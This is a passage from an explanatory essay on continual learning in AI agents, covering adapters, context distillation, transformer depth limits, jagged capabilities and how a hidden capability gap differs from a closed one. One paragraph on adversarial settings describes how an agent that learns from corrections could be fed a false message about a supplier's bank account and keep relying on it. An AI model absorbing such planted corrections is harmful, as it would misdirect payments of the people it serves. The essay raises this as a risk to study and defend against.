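If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many as *W*, and training adjusts only those. The developer can keep the trained *B* and *A*, called an adapter, in a small separate file, or add *BA* to *W*, which leaves the model the same size.

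The choice of training examples matters a great deal. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on invented facts, such as the existence of a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. The models saw either the same statement repeated in two formats or 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences. Lenient grading accepted any answer that contained the fact, while strict grading required the right answer to the question. The lenient score was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than the strict one after repetition, but only 3 to 4 points higher after varied examples.

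So an accounting model trained by repetition might tell you that the mill invoices in cents and still flag an invoice for 60000, which is $600, as over a $5,000 limit. The context window sets a high standard for comparison, since the original model scored 91% on lenient grading with the fact in its prompt and 4% without it.

The training set for the mill should also include other clients' invoices, or the model may start dividing everybody's by 100. Nobody can check the lesson by reading the adapter, and later weight updates can damage the lesson. The adapter works only with the model it was trained for. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also predicts that separate weights for each user will undo much of the saving from running many users' requests together.

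Context distillation is a way of producing the training signal from the context itself. It often goes together with an adapter, which is where the result ends up. The model already handles the mill's invoices correctly when the correction is in its window, so it can teach a copy of itself that doesn't see the correction. In Zhang and colleagues' version, this goes roughly as follows:

1. The model reads the context and writes questions for which it would matter, such as "Is the mill's invoice for 60000 over the limit?"
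2. It answers them with the context in view.
3. A frozen copy, the teacher, goes through each answer with the context. Another copy, the student, goes through the same answer without it.
4. At each token, the algorithm compares the probabilities that the two assign to what comes next and adjusts the student's newly added weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

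KL(*p*ₜ ‖ *p*ₛ) = Σ *p*ₜ(*v*) log [*p*ₜ(*v*) / *p*ₛ(*v*)]

Here *p*ₜ and *p*ₛ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. The sum runs over every possible next token *v* and is zero only when the two agree completely. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the student writes the answers itself, without the context, and training moves its probabilities toward the teacher's at each token. The student therefore practises in the situations its own mistakes lead to.

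Zhang and colleagues measure success by how much of the context's benefit the model keeps. If a model answers 20 of 100 questions correctly without the context, 90 with it, and 82 after distillation with the context removed, it has recovered 62 of the 70 points, or 89%. They recovered about this share in a model with 14 billion weights after distilling 50 facts into it one after another, with almost no loss on unrelated tasks. However, facts are probably the easiest thing to distil.

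Because the teacher is the same model, distillation mostly passes on what the model could already do with the context. Zhang and colleagues call a problem that the context fixes a "memory failure". When a model does badly even with the context, it may have a "capability failure", which their method is not meant to fix. For example, if the agent has the rule that the invoices are in cents in its context and still adds them up wrongly, writing that rule into its weights will not help.

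### Hard cases

Developers release better models every few months, partly in response to what users did with the old ones. Mowshowitz has said that in this sense models in general are learning continuously. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new versions, along with one-off fine-tuning by a user, because neither adapts continuously and by itself. The flour mill example supports excluding new versions, because it shows that a product line can learn from its users without the firm's agent doing so. The next version will probably be a better accountant, but it won't know about the mill's cents unless the developer happened to train on that firm's chats. The boundary gets less clear as updates speed up. Cursor, for example, has retrained a coding model on users' reactions as often as every five hours.

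Looking something up in a tax manual isn't learning either, because the agent will have to look it up again next year and will be no better at it. The agent does learn if it saves the bookkeeper's correction in the same database. Sometimes the bookkeeper writes the note instead. The system still improves from experience, but most of the learning is done by a person, whose time is scarce.

An agent might also write a small program that converts the mill's files and save it for later. Pacchiardi and colleagues put saved skills at the storage level and changes to an agent's architecture at the parameter level. The saved program would therefore be CL2, and a rewritten harness that sent every invoice through it would be CL3, though neither changes the model's weights. Both are lasting improvements from experience and should count as continual learning. The gains can be large. One research system,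 the Self-Improving Coding Agent, went from 17% to 53% on a software benchmark by editing its own code.

A system can change its weights without learning continually. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) includes a method that updates some of the model's weights for each input and then resets them before the next one. That model has lost whatever it learned from the mill's first invoice by the time the second arrives, while an agent that wrote the lesson in a one-line text file still has it.

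### Are context and notes enough?

The AI researcher Daniel Paleka has one of the simplest plans for continual learning, which is to use a long context, put all useful feedback in a notes file, and turn any section of the file that gets too long into a skill. He sees no need for fine-tuning.

In February 2026 the policy writer Dean Ball said that new coding agents had made the problem look more tractable than he had thought. When Ball gave Claude Opus 4.6 a complex project, it looked through his earlier ones. It might notice, for instance, that a dataset had needed a non-obvious cleaning step two months earlier, and plan for that step this time. A software engineer picks up this kind of knowledge over weeks on the job, and Ball struggled to see why it shouldn't count as learning.

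The economist Samuel Hammond argued that in-context learning is almost all you need. The intermediate results that a model stores for its context make it behave as if its weights had changed, and Hammond expects that developers will eventually compile these results into small weight updates between sessions. But as long as better base models come out every few months, he sees little to gain from going further. Mowshowitz adds that a company that trains its own lessons into a model has to repeat the work for every new version or stay one version behind.

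Patel objects that a text summary loses tacit skill, but he made an exception for software engineering because so much of it is already text. Ball's example fits that exception. Code, comments and error logs record most of what mattered in an earlier project, so an agent can look it up. A podcast editor's sense of which clip will work leaves no such record. The editor could write down "cut the small talk", but probably not how to recognize the small talk worth keeping. So Ball and Patel may both be right about the jobs they have in mind.

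*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared eight methods on the same small model, with 8 billion weights, and concluded that changing the prompt alone was not enough in most settings. One method that rewrites the model's instructions raised its score on financial questions by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of the gain when it moved on to biology. This is weaker evidence against notes than it seems, because the method carried one evolving prompt through unrelated subjects. An agent following Paleka's plan could have saved the finance instructions in a skill and opened them again when needed. In another test, where each action changed the setting for the next, a playbook of notes beat the unimproved model at every length of task chain, and so did ordinary fine-tuning.

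### Byrnes's argument about imitation

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, thinks much of this debate uses too weak a standard for continual learning. Notes help a system keep track of information, but his examples of real continual learning are systems that build new knowledge, such as AlphaZero, which went from random play to expert level by playing against itself. Such a system has one rule for choosing its next action and another for permanently changing its weights, and it builds on what it has already learned. He says no set of notes could replace the twenty years in which a 15-year-old becomes a world expert.

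LLMs get much of their ability from pretraining, which teaches them to imitate text by people who do learn this way. Byrnes asks whether a model could acquire the learning process itself by imitation. He imagines a game-playing program that starts with random weights and adjusts them as it improves at the Atari game Breakout over a million rounds. A transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, is trained to predict the program's moves, and then the transformer's weights are frozen. Byrnes asks whether it would keep improving for another ten million moves and discover strategies that were not in its training data.

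Byrnes argues that the frozen transformer could not imitate the original program's improvement in practice. The program improves because its weights change, and the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of millions of these changes in its temporary activations. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this by finding the program's learning algorithm and running it. In practice, he argues, the only way to know what millions of steps of learning will produce is to carry them out, which is no longer imitation.

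Byrnes makes a related argument about long contexts. Suppose a developer removes all linear algebra from an LLM's training data and then puts the textbooks in its context window. To understand eigenvectors you need matrix multiplication, and for that you need matrices. An LLM computes each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the layers before it. Concepts in the weights are available from the start of the pass, but the model has to work out concepts that are only in the context window again on every pass. He thinks it would run out of layers before it got to eigenvectors. A human student's brain would gradually change until the books made sense.

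One commenter replied that models can write down intermediate conclusions. The early layers can then read what the late layers produced on the previous pass, so the number of layers no longer limits the length of the reasoning. The commenter added that reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations that suit it especially well. Byrnes answered that such notes are just more textbook, which the model again has to understand in a single pass. The commenter agreed that current models would fail the linear algebra test but found it hard to rule out that later ones would pass. The commenter also doubted that automating AI research would require learning that deep.

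Another commenter thought the problem was the transformer, not imitation. However it was trained, a transformer can carry out only about as many steps of learning in one pass as it has layers, while a recurrent network, which keeps updating an internal state, has no such limit. In a toy experiment that supports this view, a reader trained a small recurrent network to imitate a simple algorithm that learns which of several options gives the highest reward. The training examples were 50 steps long, and the network continued to learn until step 100. This task is far simpler than inventing a field of mathematics, but the result suggests that imitation can sometimes pass on a way of learning.

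A more ambitious counterexample failed. A commenter cited a paper in which a model trained on another system's learning history appeared to outperform that system. Byrnes suspected that the paper's graph left out the original system's later, better performance, and the commenter admitted misreading it.

When Byrnes wrote, nobody had run the linear algebra experiment, so his argument rests partly on intuition about what fits in a single pass. He also pointed out that LLMs had not been developing new conceptual frameworks in mathematics. AI has since solved a Millennium Prize problem, which shows how much a model can do with the concepts it has. But Patel remarked that AI had shown little ability to ask deep new questions, which also fits Byrnes's view. Neither the mill's invoices nor most of what a new employee learns in the first month requires new concepts of this kind.

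Even if Byrnes is right about imitation and context, a developer could write a program that repeatedly collects a model's experience and trains on it. He expects real continual learning to come from roughly this kind of explicit algorithm for changing weights, though he doubts that LLMs could use one to develop new concepts on their own. One critic also doubted that context alone would be enough, but admitted that this way of thinking had made their forecasts worse. The critic now leans towards betting that occasional fine-tuning, or distilling a model's own reasoning back into its weights, will be enough.

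## Which failures experience could repair

Storing lessons well, in notes or in weights, helps an agent fix a failure only if it can learn the fix from its work. One job can include both failures that experience would fix and failures that it wouldn't. In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner describes a colleague at Georgetown University who works more or less full-time on a research center's finances. The university has separate, awkward portals for different parts of the job, and the guidance is scattered over many documents, some out of date. The colleague has to know whom to email, whom to phone and who can approve an exception.

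An AI agent could fail at this job for at least five reasons:

| What the agent lacks | How it might fail | What would fix it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local information | Follows guidance that is out of date | Someone tells it, or it finds out and keeps a note |
| Practice | Misclicks in an unfamiliar portal | Training on that portal or similar ones |
| Capacity | Can't read a faint receipt because the harness shrinks every image | A different model, sharper images, more room to reason, or a tool |
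| Usable feedback | Recommends a budget that nobody can judge for years | A quicker or clearer measure of success |
| A safe, digital setting | Pays a forged invoice, or can't walk over to the right office | Defenses against attack, or someone with legs |

An agent may keep failing at a task because it lacks practice or because it lacks the capacity, and the failures can look identical. A weakness that comes from how developers train a model is different from one that no training could remove, so experience might still repair some jaggedness even if it is, as Morris and colleagues call it, "a structural property of current architectures and scaling paradigms".

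### Three nested sets

To draw the line exactly, fix the model's architecture, the form of its inputs and the computation it may use for each answer, including how much reasoning it may write and which tools it may call. Say that a system can do a task if it gets 95% of fresh examples right. (Any other high threshold would do.) Then define three sets of tasks:

- *E*, the expressible tasks. At least one setting of the weights does the task, whether or not anybody could find it.
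- *T*, the trainable tasks. A developer with a realistic budget, starting from the current weights and using any data they can collect or generate, could find such a setting.
- *W*, the tasks learnable at work. The agent could find such a setting from only the feedback its job provides, such as corrections, test results and rejected drafts.

If the agent keeps notes, they count as part of the setting. Developers could collect the job's feedback too, so the sets are nested:

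*W* ⊆ *T* ⊆ *E*

A gap is architectural if the task lies outside *E*. Experience can't close it until someone changes the model, the inputs or the allowed computation. A knowledge gap is what Zhang and colleagues call a memory failure. The right context fixes it, so the task is inside *E*. The task is also inside *W* if the agent can learn the fact on the job, but it may not be able to. For example, if nobody at Georgetown mentions that a document is out of date, and following it causes no visible trouble, the agent will keep following it.

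The sets depend on the rules, including whether the model can run programs. A model that can't count 150 dots in a picture might be able to write a short program that counts them. If the harness lets it run programs, counting dots is inside *E*, and the agent might learn on the job to use the program. So a failure that looks architectural in a bare model may be one that an agent with tools can learn to avoid.

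### A proved limit, and how written steps relax it

Byrnes argued that a transformer can run out of layers in a single pass, and there is a proof of this for some tasks. Suppose a prompt has three tables listing each employee's office, each office's building and each building's fire warden, followed by the question "Who is Priya's fire warden?" To answer, you look up her office, then its building, then the building's warden, and each lookup depends on the result of the one before.

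Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, studied a more intricate version of this task, sequential function composition. The tables come in the reverse of the order in which the model needs them, and the question comes last. Each token in an LLM can draw only on earlier tokens, so while the network processes the table of wardens, it has no idea whom the question will be about. They proved that a model with *L* layers cannot compose *L* functions whenever

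*Hdp* ≤ *n*^(1/16^*L*)

Here *H* is the number of attention heads in a layer, *d* is how many numbers each head works with, *p* is the number of bits in each of those numbers, and *n* is the length of the prompt in tokens. The proof treats the layers as rounds of messages between players who each hold one table. If the messages are short and the rounds too few, many versions of the final table lead to the same messages, so the players can't give the right answer for all of them. A very small model can do the task if it has one more layer.

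Writing out the steps also gets around the limit. Once the model has written "Priya is in office 12", the next lookup can start from the first layer again. Chen and colleagues show that even a one-layer model can then do the task in *L* written steps. More generally, according to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), *T* written steps raise the cap on consecutive operations from the transformer's depth to about *T*.

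This theorem depends on no unproved assumptions, but it gives almost no indication of the size of the limit in practice. For a two-layer model with 4 heads, 64 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, *Hdp* is 4,096, and the theorem rules out the two-function task only for prompts of at least 4,096^256 tokens, a number with more than 900 digits. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) similarly points out that the bound is asymptotic, whereas benchmark prompts run to a few hundred or a few thousand tokens.

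Other results cover more problems but rest on a conjecture. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a fixed-depth transformer that answers immediately, with realistic numerical precision, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that shallow circuits can handle. If transformers can first write out a number of steps that grows as a polynomial in the input's length, they can solve everything that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Most researchers believe this second class is much larger, but the question was still open as of August 2026. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) adds that slightly more depth probably takes a transformer beyond TC⁰, while its width would probably have to be impossibly large to do the same.

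Learning from experience, such as training an adapter on a month of work, changes the weights in a model's existing layers but adds neither layers nor width. For a task that is too long for one pass, it can therefore help only indirectly, by getting the model to write out its steps or use a tool. The theorems show only that suitable steps exist. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) warns that its results do not directly imply that a model can learn to use intermediate steps well.

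### Solutions that training misses

Multiplication is an example of a task that a network can do but that ordinary training fails to teach it. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with two layers and four heads to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. With standard training, it got less than 1% of the products right. A larger network with 12 layers and 8 heads did no better.

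The same tiny network scored 100% when it was trained differently. Its examples at first included the full working, and each stage of training removed a little more of it until only the question and answer were left. So weights that solve the task did exist for this network, but standard training had not found them.

The difficulty is in the middle digits. Each digit of the answer depends on several products of single digits plus a carry. In the thousands column, for instance, the network has to add four products and the carry from the columns to the right. With standard training, the network learned the digits at both ends of the answer and got stuck on the middle ones. It got about 81% of individual digits right, but a product is correct only if every digit is. When Bai and colleagues added a training target that made the network predict the running total for each column, it reached 99%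 accuracy without training on written working.

A purer case is parity, the task of saying whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. Changing any single digit changes the answer. According to *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024), the training loss rises very steeply around weights that solve such tasks, so a small change to those weights ruins the solution. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that transformers cannot learn parity for long enough inputs, although some setting of their weights would compute it. Both results are about networks that learn parity directly, and the problem is much easier for a network that is allowed to keep a written tally.

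### What the job's feedback can reach

A task can be trainable and still be too hard for an agent to learn at work. Reinforcement learning compares successful attempts with failed ones, so it needs some of each. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run on a task far too hard for the model, in which the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps. The code was working correctly, but every attempt had failed, so the algorithm had no basis for changing the weights.

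*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) quantifies this problem with a coverage coefficient, the largest ratio of an answer's probability under the ideal model to its probability under the starting model. This is roughly how many answers you would have to draw from the starting model before seeing a good one by chance. The paper proves that the computation needed for learning is at least of this order, up to a ceiling that depends on how closely training holds the model to its original behavior. The proof is for a simplified kind of model, but the basic point probably carries over.

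Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of handling a certain type of case correctly, and sees 50 such cases a day. By trial and error alone, it would take about 55 years on average to get its first success. A developer could run a million attempts over a weekend, or start the agent on easier cases. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tried several more sophisticated training methods on a graph puzzle that the model never solved, and it still couldn't solve it. The model began to succeed when they added easier puzzles to the training set, without changing the algorithm.

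Firms do something like this for junior staff, who get simple cases first. They also show staff how to do the work. An agent given a corrected invoice, for example, learns much more than one told only that its invoice was wrong. A good manager could therefore make *W* considerably larger, but this would take up the manager's time.

### Finding out what kind of gap it is

One way to diagnose a failure is to try the cheapest repairs first and test each one on fresh cases:

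1. Supply the missing fact. If the agent now succeeds, it lacked information.
2. Add worked examples. If they help where the bare fact didn't, the model probably had most of the skill but didn't know how to apply it here.
3. Fine-tune the model on many examples. If it then handles new variants, it lacked practice. (Some ARC-AGI systems train on a puzzle's own examples just before answering, which is a quick version of this step.)
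4. Change the model, its inputs or its allowed computation.

Success on fresh cases shows fairly clearly that a repair was enough. Failure is much harder to interpret, because the fact may have been in the wrong place, the examples too few or the training method unsuitable. Someone who fine-tuned Bai and colleagues' small network the standard way, then tried the 12-layer version, would have seen both fail and wrongly blamed the architecture.

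Even success at the last step doesn't prove that the original architecture was at fault. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) laid the digits out in a two-dimensional grid instead of a line, and a model with only 321 parameters could then multiply. The grid is a much better way to represent the problem, but Bai and colleagues' network could multiply with the digits in a line.

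**The finance portals.** The first step would probably handle much of the Georgetown job, if anyone could carry it out. Toner argues that the context this job requires is very hard to paste into a context window. Nobody has a file listing which documents are out of date and which administrator prefers a phone call. An agent would have to learn this by doing the job, and each mistake would bring fairly clear feedback, such as a rejected form or an irritated reply.

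In Project Vend, Claude ran a small shop for Anthropic's employees. Toner recounts that after staff asked for tungsten cubes, Claude decided to sell metal objects without looking up their cost, and sold them at a loss. Giving Claude the cost would test whether it could then set a sensible selling price. If it could, the lasting repair would be a habit of checking costs before quoting a price, which could be recorded in one line of a notes file. The shop's accounts would provide feedback by showing the loss. In a less encouraging example from Toner, someone offered Claude $100 for drinks that cost $15, and Claude said only that it would consider the offer. If it already knew the price of the drinks, missing information didn't cause that failure.

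Patel gave models 5 out of 10 for tasks such as tidying up his podcast transcripts. Giving a model a list of guests' names and technical terms would fix some errors, and showing it a few old transcripts beside their edited versions might fix more. If neither was enough, a developer could fine-tune the model on hundreds of these pairs. Each episode produces a new pair, so tidying transcripts is a better candidate for learning on the job than choosing clips, where the only feedback is a view count.

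**Counting line crossings.** Toner points out that models which got about half of a set of PhD-level science questions right in 2024 struggled to tell whether two lines crossed once or twice. The example comes from *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether four leading models could count 0, 1 or 2 crossings in simple charts. Their average accuracy was 57%, compared with 33% for guessing. The task didn't require any facts the models lacked. Across the paper's tests, adding two worked examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't help.

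Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the image-processing part of two small open models, and it counted crossings with at least 99.47% accuracy. The complete models scored 33% and 38% on the same task. The language part had received the information needed to count the crossings, so the gap looks much more like a lack of practice than a limit of the input.

Models have improved since, but related weaknesses remain. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), a July test that requires looking repeatedly at pictures, included a task that involved putting line intersections in order. All six frontier models scored 0 out of 5 on it, while people scored 5 out of 5. Over all 85 items, the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6% and people averaged 96.1%. An agent whose job was reading charts would see many lines, but it would learn from its mistakes only if somebody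 noticed them. This failure may therefore be inside *T* and, in most offices, outside *W*.

### Two attempts to train a weakness away

Fu, González and colleagues (2025), in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, fine-tuned models to read analog clocks. An early version of GPT-4o consistently failed at this, but after fine-tuning it read most new times fairly accurately on clocks of the same design. GPT-4.1 could already read those clocks, so they also tried distorted faces, and ordinary faces with thin, arrow-headed hands. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 300 images from each set. These are its average errors on 150 test times:

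| Clock | Before | After | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 232 seconds | 34 seconds | 85% |
| Distorted face | 1,381 seconds | 784 seconds | 43% |
| Thin, arrow-headed hands | 3,727 seconds | 2,894 seconds | 22% |

Training reduced the model's error proportionally more on ordinary clocks, which it already read well, than on clocks with thin hands. Its error on thin-handed clocks was 16 times its error on ordinary clocks before training and 86 times afterwards, though the difference in seconds shrank. This fits a suggestion by Morris and colleagues that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning may make models' abilities more uneven. The largest errors came from confusing the hands with one another. Fu and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to tell the hands apart by thickness, a rule that can fail on other clocks.

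The fine-tuning seems to have included all three designs, so the odd clocks were not strictly new to the model. Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*. They taught a small model to count up to 99 characters in text, then fine-tuned it to count black stones in pictures of Go boards that held at most 49. The model was 100% accurate on boards with 0 to 49 stones and 0% accurate on boards with 50 to 99, though it still counted up to 99 characters in text perfectly.

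The model had learned to connect 50 pictured quantities with their names without learning to count, but its image features still held information about larger quantities. A simple classifier trained only on boards with up to 49 stones could use those features to recover the right number all the way to 120. When the model judged whether a board and a line of text showed the same quantity, it was right more than 70% of the time for 50 to 99 stones, where guessing would give 50%. But when it had to name the number, it tended to answer 49, 5 or 6, or nothing at all.

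Pang and colleagues found a similar breakdown in Qwen3-VL, a large open model, and concluded that more data alone won't solve the problem. That may be too pessimistic. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) measured how many dots models could count with about 80% accuracy, and found limits from 3 for Grok 4.20 to about 150 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two Gemini models typically used about 480 hidden reasoning tokens per answer, so they may be counting in steps rather than at a glance. Even so, counting was the weakest of 21 visual abilities in *HumanSightBench* (2026), a November test that included GPT-6 Astra, and no model scored above 27.5% on it.

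The Go result suggests that practice may teach an agent at work to handle only the kinds of cases it has met. For example, a stock-counting agent that had only seen shelves with fewer than 50 boxes could have a perfect record and still fail completely on the first delivery of 60.

### Toner's sources of lasting unevenness

Toner thinks AI may stay jagged for a long time even as it keeps improving, and gives four reasons. Some tasks are much easier to check than others. Some depend on context that is hard to put into a context window. Some involve people who are trying to make the AI fail. And some are physical, or more physical than they look. She says AI will probably get past these barriers at different times, and doesn't claim that any of them is permanent.

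Continual learning applies most directly to failures caused by missing context. Toner suspects that someone who built a model to handle Georgetown's finances would have to do the work again for the next university. Like Patel's macrophage example, this is an argument against building a training pipeline for each employer, but a much weaker one against an agent that learns on the job. The agent would still need access to the conversations in which people explain how things really work, and it would need to learn well from them.

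Learning at work helps less with tasks that are hard to check, such as Toner's examples of business strategy, event planning and arranging children's summer camps. An agent in use sees some outcomes that its developers couldn't simulate, such as whether a child came home happy. But a family plans its summer once a year, so after a decade the agent would have only ten results from that family, each affected by the weather, the other children and luck. Pooling results from many families would help with general lessons, but less with what suits a particular child.

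In adversarial settings, learning could help or harm. An agent that remembers one forged invoice may spot the next. But an agent that accepts corrections also gives attackers a new way to deceive it, because it could learn from a false message that a supplier has changed its bank account and keep relying on it. Toner contrasts scientists' use of AI in their own research, where nobody wants it to fail, with military uses and products open to the whole web.

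With physical work, the agent often has no experience to learn from. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts for his equipment, finds that they don't quite work and builds others. He worked with a senior scientist who had decades of experience with such tinkering and could probably have given useful advice over a video call. An AI could join the same call, but it would lack that experience. Some materials research is more promising because machines can already mix the powders or liquids and measure the result, so an agent running that kind of lab would get feedback from every experiment.

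## Closing a gap or hiding it

An agent that makes fewer mistakes after a month at work may have overcome a weakness, or it may have found a way around it. For example, two clerks might answer questions about the charts in their office's old reports without knowing how to read a logarithmic scale, on which each gridline stands for ten times the one below. When a line ends halfway between the gridlines for 100 and 1,000, both clerks say 550, but the right answer is about 316.

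Ruth learns how the scale works. Colin never does, but whenever someone corrects him, he files a copy of the chart with the right answer beside it. The same charts keep coming up, and after a few months both clerks get every question right. Then the office publishes a new report. Ruth reads its charts as easily as the old ones. Colin can't find them in his file and goes back to answers like 550.

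Ruth's gap is closed. She no longer has the weakness, so she also does well on new tasks that need the same ability. Colin's stored answers hide his gap by raising his score on familiar tasks, but the weakness remains. Notes and tools can hide a gap in the same way.

### Testing for a hidden gap

A tester can tell a closed gap from a hidden one by giving each clerk fresh charts on the same kind of scale, and either removing the stored help or making it useless. For example, reprinting the old charts with different numbers on the axis makes Colin's file useless. Ruth will read the new numbers, but Colin will probably match the shape of the line to a copy in his file and give the old answer.

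The test needs more care when the help contains a method. Suppose Colin replaces his file with a single page that explains the scale. He can now read any new chart with the page in front of him, but he still has the gap without it. Testers should therefore give an AI agent new tasks both with and without its notes. If it passes only with them, it will do fine as long as the harness loads the right note.

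A missing fact is a different kind of gap. If an agent needs a note to know that the flour mill invoices in cents, that isn't a weakness worth worrying about, because no accountant could work it out without being told.

Weights can hide a gap just as notes can. For example, the model that Pang and colleagues taught to count stones failed on every board fuller than those it had trained on. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a contest built around unfamiliar puzzles, describes a similar problem on a larger scale in leading models, whose reasoning still depended on how well their knowledge covered the subject. A tester can delete a notes file but can't easily delete a memorized answer from the weights, so testing for a gap hidden in the weights depends entirely on how new the tasks are to the model.

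Changing a model's weights can also narrow a gap without hiding it, though the gap may not close. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Liu (2026) gave a model with 27 billion weights its own graded answers and let it edit those weights directly. The model became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on problems it had never seen, without using notes or extra tools.

Now suppose Colin's file covers 99% of the charts that arrive. He gets those right and guesses correctly on a fifth of the rest. Ruth is a little careless and gets 95% right, whether the charts are old or new. Out of 1,000 charts, Colin makes 8 mistakes and Ruth makes 50, so Colin has the better record despite his gap. A spot check of 50 charts would probably miss the gap, since there is a 61% chance that none of them would be new to him. A test using only new charts would reveal it, because Ruth would score 95% and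 Colin 20%.

In another version, Colin has no file but can always ask the colleague at the next desk, who reads the scale perfectly. This helps much more, because the colleague can also read new charts. But Colin has to know when to ask. If he is summarizing a long report and comes to a chart on which sales rise by one gridline, he may not realize that they grew tenfold, so he won't think to ask.

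### Ten abilities and a zero for memory

In October 2025, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to measure which human abilities AI still lacked. They defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and quality of its thinking. They took ten broad abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence based on more than a century of test results, and gave each a tenth of the total score:

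| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

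Long-term memory storage, the ability to keep what one has learned, is the only ability in the table on which both models scored zero. In one sample task, a user tells the AI always to use the Oxford comma, gives it a week's worth of other experiences, and then checks whether it still follows the rule without a reminder. The test must be run in a new session, with external tools such as internet search disabled.

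Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortion" for a system's use of a strength to make up for a serious weakness, which they warn can create "a brittle illusion of general capability." Their main example is the long context window. A model given a whole codebase in its context will seem to know the project, but this takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and doesn't scale to weeks of experience. Their other example is search, which they think hides two weaknesses. The model can't reliably recall what is in its weights, and it has no lasting memory of its own private experiences.

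*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they received the puzzles as text descriptions instead of pictures. (Adam Khoja is also a co-author of the definition.) A developer could therefore raise a model's score by adding a program that describes pictures, without improving the model's vision. The model would still fail whenever the description left out a detail that mattered.

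*a bad definition of agi* is the most direct criticism of the contortion idea. The essay argues that GPT-5's zero for memory is unsurprising because the test disables external tools. It also questions why search should count as a workaround when written reasoning doesn't. A model that writes out its steps uses its strength in language to make up for weak logic, and GPT-5 took the tests in a mode that sometimes reasons this way. The essay also gives the example of an AI made of four parts that are each stupid alone but together think like a person. Disabling some of those parts would be a strange way to test the AI's intelligence.

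This is a good objection, and the clerks suggest a partial answer, which is to judge help by how widely it works. Written steps let a model multiply numbers it has never seen, and it can write them wherever it runs. Search also helps with new questions, but only if the harness provides it and the answer is searchable. It won't find what a user told the agent last Tuesday unless something saved the conversation. By this standard, some contortions close a gap for the whole system, so it seems too strict to call them all illusions.

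A different criticism, made by Fourati (2025) in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, is that the total is an ordinary average, which lets excellent mathematics make up for having no memory at all. A stricter average that penalizes low scores cuts GPT-4 from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 from 58% (an earlier figure) to 24%. Most of GPT-5's fall comes from its single zero, in memory storage. Raising that score to 30% would bring the strict average to about 55% by the same formula, but would add only 3 points to the ordinary one. Anyone who doubts the rule about tools therefore has even more reason to doubt the strict score. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a high total can hide a serious gap. They warn that a system with a total of 90% and no memory storage would still suffer from "amnesia", and they recommend publishing the profile along with the total.

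Some of the sample questions are also poor tests of whether a gap has been closed or hidden. The test of long-video understanding asks about famous films, for example who took credit for levitating Nessarose in *Wicked*. A model that has read a plot summary can answer without watching anything. One reader who tried the film questions concluded that a model with no sight could score quite well from the wording alone. The definition partly allows for this, since the samples are meant as illustrations and evaluators are supposed to rephrase them or substitute similar questions in case a developer trained on the originals.

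### What later models changed

In August 2026, the definition's website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so Hendrycks and colleagues do not seem to have published a later profile. But there is good evidence about one of GPT-5's weaknesses, adaptation, on which it scored zero. Adaptation is a small part of on-the-spot reasoning that involves working out an unstated rule from feedback and dropping it when the rule changes. ARC-AGI-3, the test made of unfamiliar puzzle games, requires a similar ability.

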